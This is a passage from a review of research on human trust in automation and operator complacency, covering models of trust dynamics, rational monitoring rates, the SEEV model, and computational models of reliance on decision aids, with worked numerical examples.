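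Lee and Moray first used a regression that predicted trust from the plant's current performance and any current fault. This left out the past, so they added it in a second equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write as follows:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

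Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's output divided by its input, F marks whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random variation. The weights A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and the φ terms set how much carries over from the trial before. Trust has inertia because it depends partly on trust in the previous trial. A fault has its largest effect immediately, and the effect then fades exponentially over the following trials, which Lee and See describe as a first-order process.

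A simplified version shows how such a process behaves. Let T run from 0 to 1, and let P now be 1 when the automation gives a correct output and 0 when it gives a wrong one. After each output, trust moves a fifth of the way towards the result:

T(next) = T + 0.2(P − T)

The figure of 0.2 is illustrative. Starting from 0.90, a single failure reduces trust to 0.72. Successive correct outputs then raise it to 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.91, so it takes five successes to undo one failure. Even then, the failure still has some effect, because six successes in a row would have brought trust to 0.97. A larger fraction than 0.2 would make trust follow the machine's performance more closely but also make it more volatile. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) uses an update of the same form in a computational version of the framework.

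In Yang and colleagues' own experiment, failures also changed trust more than successes did. Seventy-five people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received advice from an imperfect aid, gave a final answer and rated their trust on a 100-point scale. Depending on the circumstances, wrong advice lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points, while correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

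Most of this difference may not require any special sensitivity to failure. It could arise if trust always moved by the same fraction of the distance available to it. By the end of the session, trust averaged about 57, 74 and 82 points in the groups whose aids were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, or roughly 71 overall. From 71, trust can fall by 71 points but rise by only 29, so under this rule falls would be about 2.4 times as large as rises. In Yang and colleagues' two comparisons, falls were about 2.6 and 3.1 times as large. The calculation is rough because trust was not at 71 throughout.

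The rule leaves out other factors that affected trust in the same experiment. Wrong advice lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points when it led people to give up a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they kept their own and the error did no harm. Correct advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, which suggests that trust in an aid is related to how well people do without it. This complicates Lee and See's account, in which trust and self-confidence are separate influences on reliance.

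Trust may also recover more slowly than it first grew. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people rated their trust at each intersection of a drive with imperfect automation. Their trust grew, dropped sharply at the first lapse in reliability and then rose again more slowly. A single fixed fraction can produce this slower recovery only if trust after the drop was still higher than at the start of the drive. The pattern varied enough between individuals that the researchers doubted that one general model could describe everyone.

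Lee and See stress that the predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. In the studies they review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error. This could help explain why consistency mattered more than accuracy in the early complacency experiments. But the comparison is imperfect, because an operator can compensate for a pump that always runs 10% too slow, whereas participants watching the gauges could not tell which fault the automation would miss next.

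### What the time-series model accounted for

The dynamic account fits both trust ratings and behaviour well. Lee and See report that a time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in people's reliance on the automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) gives more precise figures of 60.9% to 86.5% across the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults supported the same model.

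These figures reflect more than the effect of trust. Lee combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control, and later found that these biases corresponded to general attitudes to automation. Models of this type also use earlier values of the behaviour they predict, so some of the fit may come from people's tendency to keep doing what they were doing. The results strongly support the framework as a whole, in which several influences act over time, but provide weaker support for trust as the main influence.

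The equation is also difficult to apply outside the original experiment. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it needs measurements of performance and faults from that experiment, and that nobody tested the assumption that trust is a simple weighted sum of these. An office worker using an AI assistant, for example, has no obvious equivalent of a pasteuriser's output divided by its input.

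### How high trust can sustain itself

The loop can mislead people about the automation. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more. People who check it less often also notice fewer of its errors, so their trust can keep growing even though the automation occasionally fails.

Suppose 10% of an aid's outputs are wrong and a user checks half of all outputs at random. Checking an output always reveals any error in it, and unchecked errors go unnoticed. Out of 100 outputs, ten are wrong and the user discovers five. If the user counts everything else as a success, the aid seems to fail only 5% of the time. Under the simple update rule, average trust would settle near 0.95 instead of 0.90. If the user then becomes less careful and checks only one output in five, the apparent failure rate drops to 2% and trust rises towards 0.98, even though the aid has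 not improved.

This happens only because the user treats an unchecked output as a correct one. Five errors in 50 checks is still 10%, so someone who counted only the checked outputs would estimate the error rate correctly, although from less evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's loop of learned carelessness depends on the same mistake, but the arithmetic shows that a person can reason consistently from what they see and still trust too much.

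Low trust can also sustain itself. An operator who switches the pump to manual no longer sees how the automatic controller performs, so nothing restores the operator's trust. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiments when the automation became reliable again. The effect should be weaker with automation that people can observe without using, such as a system that marks possible targets on a screen. It could also widen small differences in trust between operators, because one who trusts the automation enough to try it will gain trust from good results, while one who doesn't try it learns nothing about its performance.

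### Excess trust or sensible economy

This cycle is one of Lee and See's explanations for the poor monitoring that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults gave similar results, so the misses were not limited to novices or to tests with unrealistically frequent failures.

Lee and See add another possibility, which they take from Neville Moray. Looking at a gauge takes time away from other tasks, and most looks at a reliable system reveal nothing. People might therefore be monitoring at about the rate that best balances the time lost against the chance of a failure. At that rate, they would miss some failures even if they knew exactly how reliable the automation was.

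Lee and See do not choose between the explanations, and the experiments they cite could not show which is right because those experiments mainly measured how many failures people missed. Other evidence might distinguish them. If people monitor too little because they overtrust the machine, telling them its true failure rate should make them look more often, provided they believe it. If they already know the rate and monitor less to save effort, telling them should make no difference, but they should look more often when failures become more serious or looking becomes easier.

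In one study in the review, participants detected later automation failures much better after they took over the gauges for ten minutes. This improvement is hard to interpret. The break from automation may have reduced excessive trust, but practice may also have helped participants read the gauges faster, which would change how much monitoring was worthwhile.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

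Lee and See recognised that people start with different levels of trust, but their diagram focuses on what happens during use. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, *Trust in Automation*, covered 127 studies from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013 and divided the variation in trust into three layers. *Trust in automated vehicles* credits Marsh and Dibben with proposing the layers earlier, so Hoff and Bashir's main contribution was to organise the newer evidence around them.

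Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation before encountering a particular system. It varies with factors such as personality, culture and age. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as the weather on a road or the person's mood and mental load. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. As *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains, Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which people have before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which develops as they use it.

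In the simple update rule, dispositional trust and initial learned trust would help set the starting value, and dynamic learned trust would change after each output. Researchers therefore have reason to measure trust before, during and after use, because a single rating at the end cannot show whether someone arrived with high trust or acquired it from a run of correct outputs. Designers would also need different remedies for learned and dispositional trust, since feedback from the machine can correct what a person has learned about it but may do little to change a lifelong attitude.

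High dispositional trust does not necessarily lead to complacency. Lee and See cite a 1993 result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people who scored high on the complacency potential questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of constant-reliability automation, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. A simple trust account predicts the reverse. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, as some research on trust between people indicates, but they offer this explanation as a possibility for further study.

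The situational layer is harder to reconcile with Lee and See's framework, in which workload and trust both influence the intention to rely on automation. Hoff and Bashir say that mental load can also change trust itself. If a busy operator stops checking a gauge, the operator's trust may be unchanged in Lee and See's framework, while in the layered model situational trust may have risen. Researchers could investigate this by collecting trust ratings as workload changes, to see whether they change along with reliance. Workload may act in both ways, because Hoff and Bashir also identify conditions that strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance. *More Than a Feeling* describes a later three-layer framework that combines the two models. It keeps a general propensity to trust and the two kinds of learned trust, but has no separate situational layer.

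## The view that infrequent checking can be rational

A missed failure does not by itself show that an operator was complacent. A person with several tasks does best to check reliable automation only occasionally, so even someone who monitors as well as possible can miss a fault that comes and goes between checks. Neville Moray, whose idea of economical monitoring Lee and See adopted, made this argument with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and developed it in 2003.

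To catch every fault, an operator would have to watch the automated task almost continuously, which would defeat the purpose of automating it. Moray and Inagaki therefore held that researchers can infer complacency only when someone looks at the automation less often than the best strategy requires. Moray classifies people by how often they look, regardless of what they find. Those who look too rarely are complacent, those who look too often are sceptical, and those who look at the right rate are "eutactic".

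In the 1993 cockpit experiment, participants had ten seconds to respond to each automation failure. Someone who checked the gauges once every 30 seconds, at regular intervals, and always recognised a fault on sight would catch a third of the failures, about as many as the constant-reliability group caught. Checking every 12 seconds would catch roughly 82%, as the variable-reliability group did. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much checking more often would harm performance on the joystick and fuel tasks, and on how much a missed fault matters. Parasuraman and colleagues did not calculate the best rate of checking. Participants' performance when they did all the tasks by hand can't be used as a substitute, because they then had to catch every fault themselves and had more reason to look.

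Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for safety investigators, quotes their remark that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If a designer puts a reading behind two menus, each check takes longer and the best rate of checking falls. Operators will then miss more faults even though they are no less careful.

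### The sampling theorem and Senders's dials

A researcher needs a figure for the right rate of checking before saying that someone checks too rarely. Moray and Inagaki took theirs from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which applies to signals that vary continuously, such as the position of a pointer on a dial. If a signal's bandwidth, the frequency of its fastest component, is W cycles per second, an observer needs at least 2W regularly spaced samples per second to reconstruct the signal. A pointer that swings back and forth once every ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second, so the observer should look at least once every five seconds.

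John Senders tested whether people look at instruments in this way. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes his 1964 experiment, in which five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved randomly, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles a second. A camera filmed the students' eyes for three minutes of each hour. The number of looks per second at a dial increased linearly with its pointer's bandwidth, W, following 0.05 + 2.44W with a correlation of 0.98. The students had apparently learned how fast each pointer moved and looked at it roughly as often as the theorem requires.

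Senders's further experiments, with five high school students and six dials, agreed less well with the theorem. The relationship was again almost perfectly linear, but the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. On this line, the students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem required and at the fastest about half as often. By Moray's definitions, they were sceptical about the slowest dial and complacent about the fastest. Senders suggested that they forgot where the slow pointers were and had to look again, which left less time for the fast ones. People who can also see how fast a pointer is moving need only half as many looks, but that would not explain why the slope differed so much between four dials and six.

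Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and their results were close to Senders's. They also recorded the pointers and the eyes together, which Senders could not do. Participants looked at irregular intervals, and their chance of looking at a dial depended on the pointer's angle and speed at that moment. This is sensible, because a pointer close to the threshold needs another look sooner than one far away. The average rate of looking is therefore an incomplete measure of monitoring, since a person can look seldom but at the right times.

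More fundamentally, the theorem is a poor standard for complacency because it gives the number of looks an observer needs to know everything about a pointer, regardless of whether that knowledge is worth having. Two pointers that move equally fast require equal numbers of looks, even if one shows cabin pressure and the other the temperature of the galley. The theorem also ignores the time that looking takes from other tasks. Together, Senders's six dials required 2.4 looks a second, which might be possible for someone with nothing else to do but not for someone who also has to fly. The theorem also fits automation failures badly, because a valve controller that works for months and then sticks has no regular frequency that an operator could double to work out how often to look.

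### What a look costs and what it is worth

Jaime Carbonell proposed a model in the 1960s that does include costs. Eisma and colleagues describe it as a queue in which instruments compete for the operator's attention. Each instrument has a momentary risk, which depends on the probability that its pointer will cross the threshold and the cost if it does. This risk grows until the operator looks at the instrument, which resets it to zero. The best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk. An operator who follows this strategy will sometimes miss a fault on a low-risk instrument, as Moray and Inagaki argued.

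A better-known alternative is the SEEV model of Christopher Wickens and colleagues, named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common version is:

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the likelihood that a person looks at area A. S is salience, or how much the area stands out from its background. EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is expectancy, or how often the person expects something to change there, which corresponds to bandwidth in Senders's experiments. V is value, or how important it is to notice events there or how bad it is to miss them. The lower-case letters are weights that researchers choose or estimate.

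For example, suppose all the weights are 1 and a gauge scores 1 for salience, 1 for effort, 3 for expectancy and 2 for value. Its total is 1 − 1 + 3 + 2 = 5. If a joystick display scores 7, the gauge should receive 5 of every 12 looks, or 42%. When automation takes over the gauge, the person expects fewer events that need attention, so expectancy drops from 3 to 1 while value stays at 2. The gauge's total is now 3, and its share of looks falls to 30%.

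Eisma and colleagues found signs of the effort term in their data. Participants' looking matched the theorem more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, so that their eyes had less far to travel. But every dial was equally important in this experiment and in Senders's, so neither experiment shows how people weigh the consequences of a miss.

SEEV predicts where people look, not where they should look. A flashing light attracts attention even when it means nothing, so a person whose attention follows all four terms is not necessarily monitoring well. Expectancy and value are the most plausible terms to include in a standard for good monitoring, along with effort to the extent that it takes real time. But adding expectancy to value assigns many looks to an important instrument even when nothing on it can change. Some versions multiply the two, which is closer to how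 expected loss is usually calculated.

We can make that calculation directly for a decision aid. Checking its advice is worthwhile when:

probability of failure × chance of catching the failure × loss > cost of checking

Suppose an uncaught failure adds 300 seconds of work, a check catches 90% of failures, and each check takes 4 seconds. If the aid fails 2% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 = 5.4 seconds, which is more than the time it takes. At a failure rate of 1%, it saves only 2.7 seconds, which is less. The break-even point is just under 1.5%. With an aid that fails 1% of the time, a person who never checks will accept every piece of wrong advice but still finish sooner, on average, than a colleague who checks everything.

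A check can take up more time when a person has other tasks, which can change whether it is worthwhile. If looking away from a joystick for 4 seconds causes another 4 seconds of corrections, the check takes up 8 seconds and is no longer worthwhile at a failure rate of 2%. The same person with the same aid should then check when idle and skip the check when busy. The rational view therefore predicts that people in the 1993 experiment would miss failures mainly when they had other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts the same, so the finding does not favour either account.

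The size of the loss matters just as much. With an aid that fails once in 10,000 uses, a 4-second check is worthwhile only if a failure loses more than about 12 hours. Few office errors lose that much time, but a plane crash is far worse. The argument that infrequent checking is rational is therefore weakest in aviation, where the concept of complacency originated. The argument also depends on whose losses count, because a check that isn't worth the operator's time may be well worth it to the passengers.

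### Parasuraman and Manzey's reply

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency must be judged against a standard. In their working definition, as summarised by Innes-Jones (2012) in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, a person monitors an automated system less often than some optimum, and this has an observable effect on performance. They disagreed with Moray and Inagaki about whether anyone had shown that operators check too little. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that experiments comparing operators with a normative model, a stated standard of how much checking is right, had shown this and had ruled out the rational explanation.

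Those experiments used the space-capsule simulation and judged operators against complete verification, which means opening every reading needed to confirm a diagnosis. This standard improves on counting missed failures because it measures checking directly. It also avoids the sampling theorem's difficulty with sudden faults, since the alarm signals when a check is due.

But complete verification does not appear to account for the time that checking takes. It specifies what an operator must open to be sure of a diagnosis, and a rational operator may not want to spend the time needed to be sure. Suppose an aid is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong repair wastes 300 seconds, and each reading takes 4 seconds to open and has a 70% chance of exposing a wrong diagnosis. The first reading saves an average of 10.5 seconds, so it is worth opening. If it agrees with the aid, the probability that the diagnosis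 is wrong falls to about 1.6%. A second reading would then save only about 3.3 seconds, less than the 4 seconds it takes to open. The operator should stop after one reading, but an experimenter who used complete verification as the standard would call this complacency.

These figures are invented, and if the loss were larger or the readings quicker to check, the operator should open every reading. The figures show only that an operator can rationally leave some readings unchecked. To rule out the rational account, Parasuraman and Manzey would need to show that the operators who skipped readings lost more by doing so than they saved.

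An experimenter could defend complete verification as a standard by instructing operators to confirm every diagnosis. An operator who skipped a reading would then be breaking a rule, even if the check wasn't worth the time. Many workplaces have such rules because a manager or regulator has already decided that the check is worthwhile. It would therefore be reasonable to define complacency at work as anything less than complete verification, but an operator could still expect to gain more than they lose by breaking the rule. Innes-Jones makes a similar point about safety procedures, which people tend to violate when the time saved seems to outweigh the risk.

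### Monitoring measured against a costed optimum

Researchers have tried at least once to calculate the optimum that Moray and Inagaki asked for. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modelled a flight simulation in which people did several tasks while automation did one. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

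Their first finding counts against the view that these participants were simply being efficient, since their monitoring was less efficient than it could have been. The second is hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's loop of learned carelessness, which predicts that monitoring should get worse during uneventful use. But the participants could still have been complacent in Moray's sense, because a person can move closer to the optimum and still check too rarely.

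Bagheri and Jamieson also found that the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This is compatible with the break-even rule, in which a check is worth less when failures are rarer, if all the reliability levels are on the same side of the break-even point. In the example above, a person should check the aid whether it fails 2% or 40% of the time. The automation in the early complacency experiments missed at least one fault in eight, so checking may have been worthwhile at every level tested.

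That would help the rational account explain why people with constant-reliability automation did no better when failures were more frequent. We would expect them to do better if they adjusted their looking to the failure rate, but not if the best strategy stayed the same. The same point would not explain why people did so much better when reliability varied. A defender of the rational view could answer that people have an extra reason to look when reliability varies, because each look also helps them work out how reliable the automation currently is.

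The constant-reliability group still did worse after the experimenters switched the automation off, which is harder to explain as a rational choice. Both groups now had the same faults to catch and the same other tasks, so the best rate of checking should have been the same for both. The constant-reliability group may have had less recent practice in spotting faults, or may have kept a habit that no longer suited the situation. Either explanation involves more than choosing the best rate of checking for the current conditions.

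Research outside automation suggests that people respond to the price of information without finding the best amount. In *Costly information sampling* (2019), participants could pay for information before trying to hit a target. They adapted correctly when the costs changed, but almost all of them bought more information than was optimal. Eisma and colleagues also report that in Fleetwood's experiments with four dials, the time people spent looking at each dial changed with the points they could earn from it and the delay before they could see it. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (2021) cites a model by Wierwille in which drivers similarly adapt to traffic, keeping their average glances away from the road between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds.

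These results make it unlikely that people ignore the burden of monitoring automation. They do not show that people monitor it at the right rate, because someone can look more when looking becomes easier and still look too little. Participants in *Costly information sampling* gathered too much information, which is evidence against a general human tendency to gather too little. That finding may not apply to automation, because the participants bought information that was useful on every attempt, whereas an operator who checks a reliable aid usually learns that nothing is wrong.

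People can also weigh the trade-off sensibly and still check too little if they underestimate the failure rate. Innes-Jones describes reduced monitoring as a calculated decision in which the operator weighs a lower workload against the risk that the automation will fail, and stresses that people act on the risk they perceive. Perceived risk can fall after a single harmless outcome, which is very little evidence about a rare danger. In a study by Dillon and Tinsley that Innes-Jones reviews, managers who had experienced a near miss judged the hazard less likely and made riskier decisions than managers who had not. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, in which a team walked back along a line with trains still running because they had done so earlier that day without incident.

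The habit of counting unchecked outputs as correct, which lets excessive trust sustain itself, can also make a careful user think a decision aid's failure rate is below the break-even point for checking when it is not. Suppose the aid in the earlier example fails 2% of the time, and a colleague later has to spend the 300 seconds correcting each uncaught failure. The user values the colleague's time as much as their own but never hears about these failures. If the user checks half the outputs and catches 90% of the failures among them, the aid will seem to fail only 0.9% of the time. At that rate, a check appears to save about 2.4 seconds on average but takes 4, so the user stops checking, although each check would have saved an average of 5.4 seconds. The user has applied the rational rule correctly but is still complacent by Moray's definition.

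## Computational models that combine trust, attention and choice

A computational model has rules exact enough for a computer to calculate an operator's behaviour step by step. Researchers can therefore compare its predictions with what people did, which Parasuraman and Manzey's diagram does not allow. Some models in this field describe whether an operator responds to a fault or whether they keep the automation switched on, and others describe which answer a person gives after seeing an aid's advice.

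### Complacency as learning not to respond

In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) set out to supply a theory for a subject with many experimental results but little explanation. They represented the operator as a connectionist model, a network of simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience.

In this account, operators become complacent by learning not to respond. When they control gauges by hand, they respond to a shifted pointer by pressing a key. Once the automation takes over, pointers return to normal without their help, so they learn to associate a shifted pointer with doing nothing. When the automation then misses a fault, they leave it alone. During a period of manual control, pressing the key is the right response again, and they relearn it.

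A much simpler rule than Farrell and Lewandowsky's network can illustrate the process. Suppose the operator's tendency to respond ranges from 0 to 1, and moves a twentieth of the way towards 0 whenever the automation corrects a fault and as far towards 1 whenever the operator corrects one. Starting from 0.90, the tendency falls to 0.44 after 14 automatic corrections, the number in one ten-minute block with the more reliable automation in the 1993 cockpit experiment. If the operator then corrects 16 faults by hand, it recovers to 0.75.

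This rule is too simple to explain why people did so much better when reliability varied. It predicts that automation alternating between 14 and 9 corrections per block should produce a level of complacency between those produced by constant rates of 14 and 9, but the observed level was far below both. Farrell and Lewandowsky's network reproduces the effect of variable reliability, so it must respond to more than the number of corrected faults. It also reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of task complexity and of occasionally returning control to the operator.

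The constant-reliability group still did worse after the experimenters switched the automation off, which is hard to explain on the rational view. Learning not to respond could explain it, because a learned reaction takes time to unlearn. The same process could explain why people detected more failures after ten minutes of manual control, even though their trust did not change.

Gao and Lee group the network with "black-box" models, which connect inputs to outputs without describing the thinking in between. This seems a little harsh, since learning not to respond is a psychological process. However, the four findings the network explains all concern how well people monitor. Following wrong advice requires a response, and the findings don't show whether the same learning would lead someone to do it.

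### Trust, self-confidence and the switch to manual control

Gao and Lee turned Lee and See's verbal framework into equations that predict when an operator switches between automatic and manual control. They started from decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed in 1993 to describe how a preference develops as someone decides. The person's attention moves between possible outcomes. Thinking about the automation failing shifts an operator's preference towards manual control, while thinking about making a mistake by hand shifts it towards automatic control. These shifts add up, and the operator acts when the preference crosses a threshold.

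The original theory covers a single decision, whereas an operator makes a series of decisions that affect what they see next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that carry over from one decision to another. Let C be what the automation can actually do and A be the operator's belief about it. When the operator can see how the automation is performing, the belief moves part of the way towards the truth at each step:

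A(n) = A(n−1) + [C(n−1) − A(n−1)] / b

If b is 1, the interface conveys the automation's capability perfectly, and a larger b represents a less informative interface. When the operator cannot see how the automation is performing, the belief drifts back towards its starting value instead. The operator's belief about their own manual ability, M, follows the same rules. The two beliefs determine trust, T, and self-confidence, S, and the difference between these is the preference for automatic control, P:

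T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sA(n) + ε

S(n) = (1 − s)S(n−1) + sM(n) + ε

P(n) = T(n) − S(n)

The fraction s sets how quickly trust and self-confidence follow the beliefs. The random term ε is drawn separately for each equation and partly represents fluctuating attention. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ and switches back when P rises above θ. Between these thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

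This example omits random variation and uses three values from Gao and Lee's simulations: s = 0.5, b = 2 and θ = 0.27. Suppose an operator's trust starts at 1 and their self-confidence stays at 0.6, so P starts at 0.4. A lasting fault then reduces the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2. Over the next five steps, P falls to 0.20, 0.00, −0.15, −0.25 and −0.31. Trust drops below self-confidence at the third step, but the operator keeps using the automation until P crosses the lower threshold of −0.27 at the fifth, and this delay is inertia. Although trust declines gradually, control changes abruptly, from fully automatic to fully manual in one step.

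After a repair, P takes five more steps to rise above 0.27 if the operator can see the automation working. If the operator can judge the automation only by using it, as with a photocopier's sorting function, P recovers only as the belief drifts back to its starting value, which would take about 90 steps at the rate Gao and Lee used. They suggest this difference may explain why people soon relied on repaired automation in some experiments, while trust never fully recovered in others.

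Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Faults sometimes affected automatic control and sometimes manual control. Participants usually spent either all or none of a four-minute trial in automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people used the automation across four conditions. Correlations between the model's trust values and participants' average ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, and the lowest was largely due to one participant who behaved differently from the rest.

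The simulated operators also tended towards one extreme or the other. On the curve Gao and Lee fitted to the simulations, the chance of using automatic control is 11% when trust is 0.5 below self-confidence, 61% when the two are equal, and 95% when trust is 0.5 above.

Gao and Lee then changed the settings one at a time in the condition where the model fitted best, at 79%. With no threshold, simulated operators kept switching back and forth, and the fit fell to 6%. It fell to 48% with no random variation, and to 38% when trust did not respond to changes in capability. But when trust had no inertia, so that it equalled the operator's current belief plus random variation, the fit was still 77%. Predicting reliance therefore depended on the threshold and responsive beliefs, but hardly on treating trust as a separate, slower-moving state. That state may matter more for predicting people's ratings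 of trust.

These fits are weaker evidence than they might appear, because Gao and Lee tuned some of the settings to fit the same data. They acknowledge that the model needs tests on other tasks. They also treat capability as a single number that depends only on faults, and that number would be hard to measure in a more complex system.

For a theory of complacency, the model's largest omission is monitoring. It predicts whether the automation is on, but not how closely the operator watches it. In the model, a poor interface slows the operator's learning, yet their belief about the automation's capability still settles at the true value. But a person who skips checks and counts unchecked outputs as correct can overestimate the automation indefinitely. To reproduce this overtrust, the model would need to make what the operator learns depend on how often they check.

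### Learning how reliable an aid is

Gao and Lee's belief equation assumes that people correct their beliefs by a fixed fraction each time. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared this rule with several alternatives by reanalysing experiments in which students classified ships on a maritime display with an automated aid. After every classification, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that its next answer would be correct. The aid's true reliability often changed without warning.

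The rule that did best overall runs two learners at once. Both use the fixed-fraction rule, but one corrects its estimate slowly and the other quickly. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large difference suggests that the aid has changed.

In one condition, the average fractions were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.38 for the fast one, and the average threshold was 0.35. Suppose both estimates start at 0.90. After one error by the aid, the slow estimate is 0.87 and the fast one 0.56. The difference is below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate. After a second error, the estimates are 0.85 and 0.35. The difference now exceeds the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate. A correct answer then raises the fast estimate to 0.59, and the person returns to the slow estimate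 of 0.85 because the difference is below the threshold again. A single learner could not react this strongly to recent errors and also change only gradually over a long session.

The two-speed rule fitted the data best overall in seven of the eight conditions, after a penalty for its extra parameters. The best-fitting rule varied much more between individuals. Among participants whose data clearly favoured one rule, between 17% and 48% in each condition followed the two-speed rule, and between 7% and 47% showed no sign of learning. A model fitted to averages could therefore describe very few individual operators accurately.

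*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a different approach, in which people build their expectations of a system from memories of earlier experiences with it. The model simulates ordinary learning and memory and has no special mechanism for trust. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues did not test this model, but they found that simpler memory rules, such as recalling a single past outcome, described some people best.

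In these experiments, participants learned after every classification whether the aid had been right. An operator who accepts a diagnosis without checking it gets no such feedback, at least not immediately. The learning rules describe how people use evidence about an aid once they have it, but a model of complacency would also have to explain how much of that evidence they collect.

### Advice in a race between two answers

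Evidence-accumulation models describe how a person makes a single quick decision, such as when an air traffic controller judges whether two aircraft will come too close. In these models, each possible answer, "conflict" or "no conflict", has a counter. Both counters rise as the controller takes in the aircraft's positions and speeds, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer.

If the threshold is 4 units, a "conflict" counter that rises by 2 units a second reaches it in two seconds, and a "no conflict" counter that rises by 1 unit a second reaches it in four. But the starting points and speeds vary randomly from one decision to the next, so the wrong counter sometimes reaches the threshold first. Raising the threshold makes answers slower but more accurate, because the better-supported answer has more time to take the lead. Researchers can observe only the answers and response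 times, so they estimate the speeds and thresholds that best reproduce them.

Advice can affect this race by excitation, which makes the counter for the recommended answer rise faster, or by inhibition, which makes the counter for the other answer rise more slowly. A person who uses an aid only through inhibition treats it as an adviser. They still need evidence from the aircraft to give any answer, because slowing one counter cannot make the other reach the threshold. With excitation, the aid can trigger a response without that evidence. For example, if the advice adds 2 units a second to the "conflict" counter, that counter can reach the threshold in two seconds.

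Response times differ depending on whether advice inhibits the counter for the opposing answer or excites the counter for the recommended one. Suppose the aircraft are in conflict and advice inhibits the opposing counter by half a unit a second. Correct advice slows the "no conflict" counter, so the right answer is chosen more often but still takes about two seconds. Wrong advice slows the "conflict" counter from 2 to 1.5 units a second, so the right answer is chosen less often and takes about 2.7 seconds. Under excitation, correct advice would speed up the right answer.

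Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, found the pattern that inhibition predicts. Twenty-four people each judged 2,400 pairs of simulated aircraft, half of the pairs with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 89% to 94% and barely changed their response times. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 89% to 73% and slowed correct answers from 2.02 to 2.48 seconds. Overall, people with the aid were right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than the aid alone.

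The fitted model was consistent with this reading. Inhibition was strong, excitation was weak, and the aid hardly changed the thresholds. Participants had a strong incentive to use the aid in this way, because the penalty for wrongly accepting its advice was nine times the penalty for wrongly rejecting it. The experimenters warned them that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was substantially larger, but did not reveal its exact size.

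In a later experiment with the same kind of task, reported in *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) varied the aid's reliability. Participants mainly treated an aid that was right 75% of the time as an adviser. With an aid that was right 95% of the time, they also accumulated evidence directly from its advice, which gave the aid more power to trigger a response. They may still have attended to the aircraft, since direct accumulation can combine with evidence from the display.

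People who accumulated more evidence directly from the advice also reported more trust in the aid. The earlier experiment had found no significant link between trust ratings and the aid's effects on accuracy or response time, but it had only 24 participants and little excitation. The later result suggests trust may affect how directly people use advice. But it is a correlation, and people might also rate an aid as more trustworthy after noticing they had relied on it.

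Of all these models, the race model gives the most precise account of commission errors. Wrong advice makes evidence for the correct answer accumulate more slowly, so the other answer is more likely to finish first. The model does not identify the cause of this slowing. A participant might have looked less carefully at the aircraft, or might have noticed the collision course but given it too little weight. Researchers would need to track eye movements to begin to separate inattention from discounting. The model also does not cover omission errors during a long watch, because the task presented each pair of aircraft and required an answer within eight seconds.

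### Trust, risk and workload in automated driving

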